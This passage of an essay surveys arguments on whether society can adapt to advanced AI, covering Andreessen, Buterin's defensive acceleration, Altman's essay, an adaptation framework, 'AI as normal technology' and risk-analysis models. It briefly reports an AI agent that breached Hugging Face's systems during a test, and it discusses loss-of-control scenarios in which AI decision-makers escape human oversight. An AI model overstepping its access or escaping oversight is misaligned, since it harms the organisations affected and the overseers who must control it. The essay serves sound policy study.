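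Andreessen calls the market an "exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system", and trusts it and its inventors to deal with whatever goes wrong. He dismisses the other parts of adaptation, listing "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "existential risk" among the names of a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology. Brown and Duguid cited the stalled growth of nuclear power as a case of society redirecting a technology. Andreessen calls it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and blames the precautionary principle. If he is right, societies sometimes respond very badly to new technologies, which should make an optimist less confident about leaving the next one to them.

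Andreessen's best argument against precaution is that delay also harms people. He believes AI could prevent deaths from causes as different as car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it down would lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". The harm from delay is real, but it has to be compared with the chance and size of a catastrophe, and Andreessen estimates neither. A five-year pause would delay AI's benefits by about five years, while extinction would eliminate them. The manifesto is a pure example of the adaptation argument because Andreessen predicts that technology will solve its own problems and concludes directly from this that nobody needs special precautions.

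Some of the sharpest replies to Andreessen came from people who share his enthusiasm. A Fortune columnist who supported techno-optimism argued in 2023 that risk management and tech ethics help define the path to Andreessen's future, and that the ride without them would be "terrifying and possibly terminal". The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who founded two AI companies, wrote in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that a good outcome requires work on the risks and will not arrive just because someone has declared it inevitable. The essay *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* grants that techno-optimism was right for almost all of human history, but argues that the growing power of technology over the last century has made the plain version outdated. This amounts to denying the premise that new technologies resemble old ones in the relevant ways.

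Andreessen's firm has not moved away from the manifesto. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed it on the a16z podcast when it appeared, and the firm republished the episode on 1 January 2026.

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress, a non-profit organisation that promotes progress, starts from much the same history but reaches a different conclusion. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, which the organisation published in 2023, he accepts that people used to make technology safe by learning from disasters. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and many X-ray technicians worked without shielding and lost their hands to radiation damage. He writes that this was a reliable path to safety, and that its only fault was that people had to die before anyone took the measures. So during the twentieth century, societies did more of the safety work in advance, through drug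 trials, building codes and product tests. Crawford regards this shift from reaction to anticipation as part of progress.

He calls safety "an achievement" and compares designing safety mechanisms for AI to inventing the seat belt. He doesn't want to slow AI down. He thinks concern for safety has become an obsession that stunted nuclear power and delayed medicines, and that companies use it to keep out competitors. He also gives his fellow optimists a tactical reason to take risks seriously, which is that a worried public will adopt someone else's solution if they offer none. But his case for safety doesn't depend on politics, or on any theory about AI acquiring bad goals. He points out that if AI controls power plants, cargo ships and financial markets, an ordinary software bug could cause a disaster.

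One reader replied that optimists oppose only "too much safety too soon", not safety itself. The reader argued that nobody can foresee the details of effective measures, so developers should improve their controls as the systems develop. This is close to Wildavsky's case for resilience. In 2023 the reader could also say that language models had "almost no control" over anything.

That has changed, as Crawford's later writing shows. Crawford (2026) describes software developers who let AI agents write all their code, and expects whole teams of agents to work like a complete software firm within about a year. He learned to manage agents by trial and error. He let one start on a to-do list app without a written plan, the app grew buggy, and he discovered that the agent had written no automated tests. He then taught his agents to write tests, have each change reviewed, and keep trial versions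 away from real data. This approach worked very well, but the errors only resulted in a faulty to-do list. Crawford still sees a need to prepare in advance. One heading in his February 2026 digest reads "Now is the time to improve security and institutions".

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out a more specific idea of the work that safety needs in a 2023 essay on his own techno-optimism. As the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #27* describes it, he wanted a path between unrestrained development and absolute government control. He calls it d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that societies should speed up the technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, without handing more power to a central authority.

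In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Monitoring caught the previous two threats early. When a new virus does spread, pocket devices can detect it in a single breath, filtered air already slows transmission, and hospitals can soon make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their device detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. This is enough that each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid dies out in two months.

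All of this adaptation works in the story because people built the equipment years earlier. Buterin expects society to cope only if it has prepared. He also thinks the balance between attack and defence decides what sort of society survives. Where attack is easy, he expects either recurring catastrophe or a protector who takes power and keeps it.

Buterin found an objection from AI safety researchers the most compelling. They said people could build all these defences if strong AI were fifty years away. But if AI that matches human abilities is three years away, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, comes three years later, they said there is no time, and someone has to slow down the dangerous technology as well as speed up the good. Buterin accepted the point and asked what regulation he would support in that case.

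Buterin's first answer is legal liability for the users of AI, the companies that deploy and develop it, and perhaps the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to do harm. Making equipment owners liable would encourage adaptation by giving everyone with a computer network or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would support a "soft pause", in which governments would prepare the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips might run only if three major international bodies signed an authorisation every week. The signatures would authorise either all the chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster.

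The soft pause restricts technology at its source, but Buterin, an optimist, proposes it to buy time for adaptation. He calls both measures stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The plan also needs rival powers to cooperate, a weakness he comes close to stating when he observes in the same essay that the world is becoming less cooperative.

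Since then, Buterin has focused on keeping people in charge of AI. In February 2026, Unchained reported his complaint that treating AI as a race towards human-level systems encourages reckless speed. In ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he objects to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI systems. This matters for adaptation because people can correct mistakes only as fast as they notice them. In April, he debated Guillaume Verdon, founder of the company Extropic, on whether anyone can or should steer AI, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). A month later, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act.

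### Altman's "gentle singularity"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says outright that society adapts. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he argues that the takeoff towards superintelligence has begun and that living through it will feel "impressive but manageable". He forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights.

Altman's essay refers to adaptation in two places, for different purposes. The first passage is about work and daily life. Altman writes that people can adapt to almost anything, and cites the way jobs changed after the industrial revolution. He concedes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects a much richer world to be able to consider policies it could never afford before. This forecast offers a good deal of reassurance and draws on the same historical record as Beck and Higgins.

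In the later passage, which is about safety, Altman sets a condition. He writes that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem first, which he describes as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want in the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He writes that society is "resilient, creative, and adapts quickly" only after setting out these steps. He expects some things to go really wrong, and trusts people to learn from them. So Altman relies on adaptation to deal with the harms that would remain after alignment was solved, such as misuse and economic upheaval, and not to dismiss the risk that a superintelligent system might act against human interests.

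Altman's position is more careful than the sentence about society suggests when quoted alone. But it depends almost entirely on the condition, and he doesn't say how hard that condition is to meet, who would judge whether anyone had met it, or what should happen if nobody does.

The longest reply came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. To the claim that people can adapt to almost anything, he answers that some events, like decapitation, kill you before you can adapt, and that people can't adapt their way out of competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. He thinks the industrial revolution is a poor guide because people remained the most capable agents after it and could move to new jobs, whereas AI that does everything better will do the new jobs too. His example is chess, where a human and a computer playing together beat the computer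 alone for a short period, until the human no longer added anything.

Mowshowitz reads the plan after alignment as muddling through, and asks what "society" means once the most capable agents are AIs. He also finds the two steps hard to reconcile, since systems that act on what people collectively want will sometimes have to refuse what an individual user wants. He does defend Altman against the commentator Matt Yglesias, who had wished that Altman would name the new policies he had in mind. Mowshowitz replies that if people come through rich, alive and in control, they can settle those questions then, with better help. His reply allows for plenty of later adaptation, but only if that condition is met.

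Others argued about the alignment condition itself. Altman illustrates misalignment with social media feeds, which serve users' short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, thought the example misleading because his main worry is that nobody will be able to align a superintelligence with any goal. Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, thought Altman had named the right goal but was wildly optimistic about achieving it.

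In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, sympathetically treats Altman's essay as a serious attempt to inform that is also meant to persuade. Before it appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of 20 per cent unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 per cent of Americans viewed AI positively. Pethokoukis leans towards expecting a gentle transition because important technologies have taken a long time to move from the laboratory into the economy. This is a reasonable argument, but it fits badly with Altman's own forecast. Altman expects new achievements to come at an immense rate, and suggests that the world may go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning to colonise space the next. Progress that fast would be hard to achieve if technologies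 spread slowly enough to keep the change gentle.

Altman expects progress to be gentle because he thinks it follows one smooth curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That smoothness makes his condition harder to apply. When he wrote, hundreds of millions of people already relied on ChatGPT every day, and he warned that a small misalignment multiplied across them could do a great deal of harm. He could fairly answer that ChatGPT is not a superintelligence, so the order of his two steps does not yet apply. But a smooth curve has no obvious point at which that order begins to apply, and he doesn't propose one.

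## The view that adaptation must be organised

The people in Buterin's imagined pandemic escape disaster because they spent years preparing. Several groups of researchers have built a programme for AI policy on the same idea. They accept that societies adapt to new technologies, but they think successful adaptation usually takes planning, money and capable institutions, so they don't see past success as a reason to relax.

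Bernardi and colleagues have developed the most systematic framework for this position. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay for general readers by a member of the team, illustrates it with road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Governments enforced speed limits and campaigned against drink-driving, and manufacturers fitted seat belts and crumple zones.

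The team wants more adaptation partly because it expects AI to become harder to restrict at source. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. As costs fall, a regulator who wants to keep a capability out of circulation has to supervise ever smaller organisations, and eventually individuals. Safeguards inside models also fail. Some developers leave them out, small teams can cheaply remove them from models whose weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) are public, and thieves may steal weights that are not public.

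### From development to impact

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from a new AI capability to the damage it causes into five stages. In development, somebody builds the capability, and in diffusion it becomes available to users. In use, somebody applies it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. The initial harm is the first harmful event that results, and the impact is whatever follows from it, such as deaths or lost income.

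Restriction at source acts on development and diffusion, and adaptation acts on the other three stages. Avoidance makes harmful use rarer, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does.

The main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive email tailored to one person. Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model that writes such emails well. A criminal uses it to target the staff of an arms manufacturer, one employee falls for the message, and the criminal gets into the company's files. The initial harm is the break-in. The impact comes later, if the criminal sells the files to a foreign state that copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

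To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can threaten phishers with punishment. The team counts punishment as avoidance because the threat works before the crime. To defend against the attack, the company can train its staff, install tools that flag suspicious emails, limit access to the most sensitive files to a few people, and require a colleague's approval each time. To remedy the harm, it can keep false documents on its servers so that the buyer cannot trust what it has bought. Governments can also reduce the incentive for engineers to work for the foreign state, since the documents are often of little use without the engineers' know-how.

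In this framework, even a remedy can be a form of anticipation, because false documents help only if they are on the server before the thief arrives. The essay's version of the example is compensation for the victim of a financial scam, which requires somebody to set up the insurance first.

The effects of the three kinds of measure multiply. Suppose avoidance deters half of the attacks, defence stops 80 per cent of the rest, and remedy removes half of the damage from successful attacks. The remaining harm is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, so *r* is 0.95, although no single measure achieved more than 0.8. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the criminals who are hardest to deter are probably also the most skilled, and defence will work less well against them. Where no remedy exists, the remaining harm doubles to 10 per cent.

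Capabilities keep changing, so a society cannot draw up one list of measures and stop. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks from advanced AI.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the suitable ones into practice and measure whether they work.

The cycle then starts again with whatever risk remains. In this account, resilience is a society's capacity to keep running the cycle. The first step depends on information, which developers could provide by reporting large training runs in advance, letting outsiders test models before release, and publishing figures on how people use them. Incident reports would also help, although AI's role in a harm is often indirect and much harder to trace than the role of cigarettes.

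The third step can fail even when everybody knows enough. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. An agency may lack money or expertise, and countries may fail to coordinate. In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute had not gained access to leading models before their release, reportedly in part because it was difficult to work with similar institutes in several countries. Delay matters most when harms compound. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that mass unemployment could lead to political instability, which would be harder to repair than the first job losses.

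The framework helps people think of measures, without any claim that the ones it lists would work or that the threats it describes are likely. It does not estimate how large *r* would be for a given threat.

### Loss of control

Bernardi and colleagues also apply the framework to a harm that, unlike phishing, nobody intends. Companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem cheaper or better. As the work becomes harder for people to check, they also rely on AI auditors. The initial harm occurs when AI systems make high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them. The impact could be a run of bad decisions, a military escalation or, if the systems pursue goals incompatible with human ones, an existential catastrophe.

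For avoidance, the team proposes that governments keep AI out of certain decisions until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as drug regulators require trials. For defence, laws could require a human decision, as a 2023 bill in the US Senate would have done for nuclear launches, and auditors could check AI decisions before anyone acts on them. For remedy, government agencies could "bust" harmful AI decision-makers, as competition authorities act against companies, and institutions could share reports of failures.

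Remedy makes sense here if humans have lost control of AI only in some places. A human regulator backed by the courts could remove one company's disastrous AI chief executive, and shared reports could alert other companies to the same fault. But the initial harm in this example is a widespread lack of effective human oversight, and an agency able to find and dismiss the harmful systems would be the kind of overseer that is missing. Such an agency would need information and powers that did not depend on AI, after everybody had grown used to relying on it.

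The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss-of-control scenario as one with "no clear path to regaining control". Remedy would be almost impossible in such a scenario, so society would have to rely on avoidance and defence. A flawed election, by contrast, can be remedied because a court that does not depend on the result can order a new one. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun votes after problems came to light.

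One of the defences that Bernardi and colleagues propose is also hard to classify. They suggest investing heavily in making AI systems act as people wish even where nobody can supervise them. This is alignment, which changes the systems themselves, so by their own definitions it looks more like restriction at source than adaptation. For the most severe harm they consider, their framework therefore depends partly on the approach it was meant to complement.

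### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also want organised adaptation, but they expect more time for it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they separate four processes. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads. Each process has its own speed limits, and because benefits and harms come mostly from use, faster invention does not necessarily bring them sooner.

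Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from about 50 applications they had catalogued in earlier work. In each, an organisation uses machine learning to predict what a person will do or what will happen to them, and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. Examples include predicting which defendants will commit more crimes and which children are at risk of mistreatment. Most of these applications still used simple statistical models that were decades old. Few used more complex methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the use of AI in such areas lags decades behind innovation, and that safety is a major reason.

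They illustrate the danger with a tool from Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly relying on a diagnosis that a doctor had already made.

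The case shows why hospitals should be slow to adopt complex models, but it is weaker evidence that they are, since doctors were already receiving the false alarms when the failure came to light. The catalogue is also limited because it covers one kind of prediction and provides little evidence about general-purpose systems that employees can start using before their organisation buys anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor give other reasons for expecting the transformation to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI developers cannot simply collect it as training data. Learning from mistakes is also slow when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours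 by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could not let them crash freely.

Software development, where adoption has been fastest, is a test case. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan said that AI was already writing most code while the number of employed software engineers continued to grow. He argued that writing code is only about a third of the job and that the rest has expanded to fill the time saved. That other work includes deciding what to build, then checking the result, integrating it and taking responsibility for it. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objected that companies designed around AI from the start might need much less human judgement.

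High-risk uses are a harder test for the argument. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly in these uses, and said the rate of adoption should be monitored. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, December 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. If this is right, the limits on the speed of adoption are failing in one of the areas where they matter most. *AI 2027*, a forecast, rejects the decades-long timescale altogether.

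### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Non-proliferation, a kind of restriction at source, means limiting how many people and organisations have access to powerful AI. Governments can attempt it through export controls, licences or bans on publishing model weights. Bernardi and colleagues want such measures alongside adaptation, while Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should reject them.

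One of their reasons is that they expect non-proliferation to fail. Much of the knowledge needed to build capable models is already public, and the cost is trivial for a large state, so enforcement would take unprecedented international cooperation. Criminals would ignore any licensing rules. As training became cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce the same restrictions.

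They also think it would make societies more fragile. If many products depend on the same few models, one weakness exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only employees of a few companies could study the most advanced systems closely enough to make them safer. If somebody leaked a model's weights, a society that had relied on keeping them secret would have few other defences ready.

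They also do not expect developers to prevent misuse by training models to refuse. Whether a persuasive email is marketing or phishing depends on what the user does with it, and a model has no information about that when it is asked to write one. They therefore want defences at the point of attack, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training. Companies already use most of these against human criminals, and they resemble the defence measures in the Bernardi framework. Security teams also need capable AI to find the flaws in their own systems, and a model trained to be useless at hacking could not help them do this.

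Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building technical and institutional capacity, for example by hiring experts into government and funding research on risks
- measures that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI
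- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as promoting competition and releasing open models.

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people who disagree about AI can agree on the first three groups. For the fourth, they advise governments to proceed cautiously and become better prepared to change course. They are candid that a change of course may be needed, but relying on one is the weakest point of the plan, because although a government can reverse a competition policy, nobody can recall a model whose weights are on thousands of private computers. They note that the further spread of such models cannot be controlled. If they are wrong about superintelligence, this part of their programme would be difficult to correct.

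### From 2025 to November 2026

Many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that they had never meant "nothing to see here". They restated their thesis as the claim that a long causal chain connects AI's capabilities to its effects on society, which gives people many points at which to intervene. They also said that unpredictable social effects make AI a more serious challenge for institutions. Few observers foresaw that flattering chatbots would harm some users, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived. They added that resilience should cover such diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

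By November 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards action. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation. They describe advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. They now say that adapting will require "dramatic institutional change", and they call resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI's risks. The 2025 essay had said that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions.

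Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two camps. One, which includes many company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The other treats existing institutions as fixed and expects technology to fit them. In medicine, for example, the first camp expects AI to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would start from the fact that trials take years and ask how to make them faster without making them less safe.

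STABL also plans to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, to give early warning of faster change. In the team's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues also grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. This concession brings them a little closer to Bernardi's team, whose recommendations include staged release, in which a company makes a model available gradually so that others can prepare.

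### Programmes and budgets

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends making resilience the central goal of public policy on AI. It concludes that doing nothing about social media, and then taking a wait-and-see approach to AI, failed to strengthen society. In July, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* listed societal resilience as one of four priorities for safety research, alongside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and control.

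The clearest result comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition in which teams built AI systems to find and repair security flaws without human help. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran it with its health counterpart, ARPA-H, and offered $29.5 million in prizes. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. This is good evidence that AI can help defenders, though hospitals and water companies still have to install the repairs.

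Much of the new money comes from AI developers. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI, describes a programme of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with the company. The programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants for protection against engineered pandemics, cyber-defence, the safety of AI models, and research on AI's effects on young people. The Foundation expects to spend a combined $25 billion on resilience and medical research in later years. Zaremba cites fire and electricity as dangers that people brought under control with building codes, testing laboratories and professional fire brigades. He adds that "no general purpose technology ever made itself safe", and that AI leaves years for work that took decades with electricity. He uses this history to support organised adaptation, and does not conclude from it that the risk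 is small.

The company has programmes of its own:

- OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a specialised biology model. It combines the two approaches, since it restricts who can use a capability in order to help defenders.
- In September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports, the company promised AI tools, training and technical help worth $1 billion, starting with essential services in the United States.
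- The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) describes 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and social resilience, which share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's software. The company will publish results in 2027.

Until outside evaluators report on these programmes, we can learn from the budgets how much funders care about resilience, but very little about *r*. The funding is also lopsided, with about a thousand dollars promised for cyber-defence for every dollar of cash for the 14 outside projects. Public money may be needed to correct this. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each organisation tends to invest too little.

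### Whether resilience weakens restriction at source

People who support resilience worry that talking about it will give developers an excuse. OpenAI made its $1 billion promise while facing scrutiny over one of its AI agents, which had breached the systems of the software platform Hugging Face during a test in July. Help for defenders is welcome, but it does not settle whether the company should have run the agent where it could reach the internet.

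The worry that the promise of adaptation will discourage restriction has some logic behind it. Suppose a technology would do 100 units of harm, and restriction at source would halve that. If nobody adapts, restriction prevents 50 units. If adaptation removes 80 per cent of any harm, restriction prevents only 10, and a government could reasonably decide that it isn't worthwhile. But it would be a mistake to base that decision on adaptation that funders have announced and nobody has delivered. If adaptation turns out to remove only 30 per cent, the unrestricted technology does 70 units of harm, and restriction would have cut this to 35.

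Bernardi and colleagues say their main concern about their own paper is that readers will take it as a call to put less effort into restriction. They reply that restriction remains crucial, that adaptation also fails sometimes, and that successful adaptation should not free developers to make risky decisions. Their reply is sound as a statement of what they recommend, but they cannot control how companies and governments use the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor show that serious advocates of resilience can oppose much of the restriction that Bernardi's team wants to keep.

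Simons and colleagues raise a related objection, that the word makes technology seem inevitable and leaves everybody else to adjust. They note that technology companies have used it to argue against regulation. The same complaint appears in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), a survey of hundreds of experts, most of whom wanted institutions to lead the work. One of them, the law lecturer Fernando Barrio, writes in the centre's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience* that people who learn to live with a system they cannot question or refuse are coping rather than becoming resilient. Someone who learns to phrase job applications for an AI recruiter has adapted, but the recruiter may be as unfair as before.

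Simons and colleagues respond by adapting the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, which was tried out on Australia, to assess what each company that supplies AI agents contributes. A widely used product makes society more vulnerable to its failure, especially once power stations or hospitals depend on it. The supplier can offset some of this with tools that detect failures early, limits on use in critical settings, and open reporting of what went wrong. Such an assessment makes it harder for a company to recommend resilience to others while adding to the risk itself. However, the first trial covered only Microsoft's public documents, so it can compare the company's stated policies with the framework's indicators but cannot show whether customers recover faster when an agent fails.

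## How structured risk analysis handles adaptation

Whether a government can safely rely on resilience depends on *r*, the share of the harm that adaptation removes. People who argue about adaptation seldom put a figure on *r*, but in structured risk analysis they have to. An analyst sets out, step by step, what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and states each estimate so that critics can see which one to dispute. Engineers developed much of the method for nuclear power, and the best-known early example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975.

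### The risk triplet and the event tree

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the standard definition of risk. In it, analysing a risk means answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a "triplet" with its probability and its damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. American nuclear regulators still define risk by these questions, as the NRC's *Probabilistic risk analysis* glossary entry explains.

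Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish a risk from a hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, for example, but crossing it is very risky in a rowboat and not in the Queen Elizabeth, because the liner is a safeguard. They write risk = hazard / safeguards, and add that more safeguards can make a risk as small as people like but never zero. Adaptation is one of the safeguards. People who warn about advanced AI are often describing a hazard, and those who answer that society will adapt are promising adequate safeguards without saying what they are.

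Analysts often find their scenarios with an event tree. They start from one event, such as a burst pipe in a reactor, and draw a fork for each safeguard that might work or fail. Each path through the forks is a scenario, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that scenario. For adaptation to a new technology, a simple tree has three forks after the hazard appears. People may or may not get a warning, they may or may not respond in time, and the response may or may not work. Harm follows unless all three go well:

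P(harm) = P(hazard) × [1 − P(warning) × P(timely response given warning) × P(response works)]

Suppose the hazard has a probability of 0.1, the chance of a warning is 0.8, the chance of a timely response is 0.5, and the chance that the response works is 0.6. The tree then has four paths.

| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Warning, but the response comes too late | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.040 |
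| Timely response that fails | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.016 |
| Timely response that works | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.024 |

The first three paths end in harm, and their probabilities add up to 0.076. Each factor seems reasonably high, but together they remove only 24 per cent of the risk. With factors of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, the probability of harm falls to about 0.019, and adaptation removes 81 per cent of the risk.

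Someone who says that society will adapt is assuming values for these factors without stating them, and if they conclude that the risk is small, they are assuming that the product of the factors is close to 1. To bring a hazard of 0.1 below 0.01, for example, the three factors would have to average about 0.965. That assumption is sometimes reasonable. Before the Y2K bug, programmers knew the date of the failure years ahead, had time to repair most of the important systems, and could test the repairs. The assumption is harder to defend when the first clear sign of trouble is the harm itself, because the warning factor is then close to zero, and so is the product.

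The tree also helps people decide what to work on. In the first set of figures, a perfect warning system would lower the probability of harm only from 0.076 to 0.070, while making every response arrive in time would lower it to 0.052. A government facing those numbers should spend any extra money on making its institutions faster, even though better monitoring is usually easier to buy.

### A frequent harm and a rare one

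Adaptation works best on harms that people meet often, and a single figure for total risk doesn't show how much of it comes from rare harms. Suppose a technology causes one harm every other year on average, doing 100 units of damage each time, and has a 0.002 probability each year of causing an irreversible harm that does 1,000,000 units. The expected annual damage is 0.5 × 100 = 50 from the frequent harm and 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 from the rare one, or 2,050 in total. If society adapts and cuts the frequent harm by 90 per cent, the total falls to 2,005, a reduction of about 2 per cent.

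Almost nobody living through this would notice the problem. Over 50 years, people would see about 25 cases of the frequent harm, and the damage it causes would fall by nine tenths. There is about a 90 per cent chance that the rare harm would not occur in that time. People would see a society that adapts very well, and they would be right about the harms they had experienced.

The conclusion depends on the rare harm's probability. If that is one in 50 million a year, the rare harm adds only 0.02 to the expected annual harm, for a total of 50.02. The same adaptation lowers the total to 5.02, a reduction of about 90 per cent, so the person who said that society would adapt was right about both the response and the risk. Before adaptation, the two harms have equal expected values when the rare one has a probability of one in 20,000 a year. A dispute that seems to be about human ingenuity may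 therefore be about whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than that.

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, describes expected cost as an often-used definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick think it misleading, because a likely small loss and an unlikely enormous one can have the same expected cost. They prefer to define risk as probability "and" consequence, rather than their product, and to show the whole curve of how likely losses of each size are. Their objection is even stronger for irreversible harm, because a society can average frequent losses over many years but would have no later years to make up for an extinction.

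### Growth models in which richer societies buy safety

Economists have argued formally that *r* might rise over time because safety is a luxury good. A fourth television adds little to a comfortable household, so as people get richer, they will give up more consumption for a better chance of living to enjoy the rest.

The models use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Small rates add up, so a hazard of 1 per cent a month gives an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe within a year. If the rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, so a long future requires the rate to fall quickly enough.

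Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the hazard rate as

δ = *k* · *A*ᵅ · *x*ᵝ

where *A* is the level of technology, *k* is a constant, and *x* is the share of its possible consumption that a society actually consumes. The rest, 1 − *x*, goes on safety, either as spending on things like pandemic detection or as output lost to bans on risky processes. Both exponents are positive, so new technology raises the hazard and safety lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, which means that a society could always reduce the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting every further gain into safety.

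An ideal planner then chooses *x* at each moment. While society is poor, the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner begins to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard eventually declines. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve. In an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner (2020) described the dangerous period as a "time of perils", when people have technologies that could destroy them but are not yet rich enough to be willing to spend sufficiently on safety.

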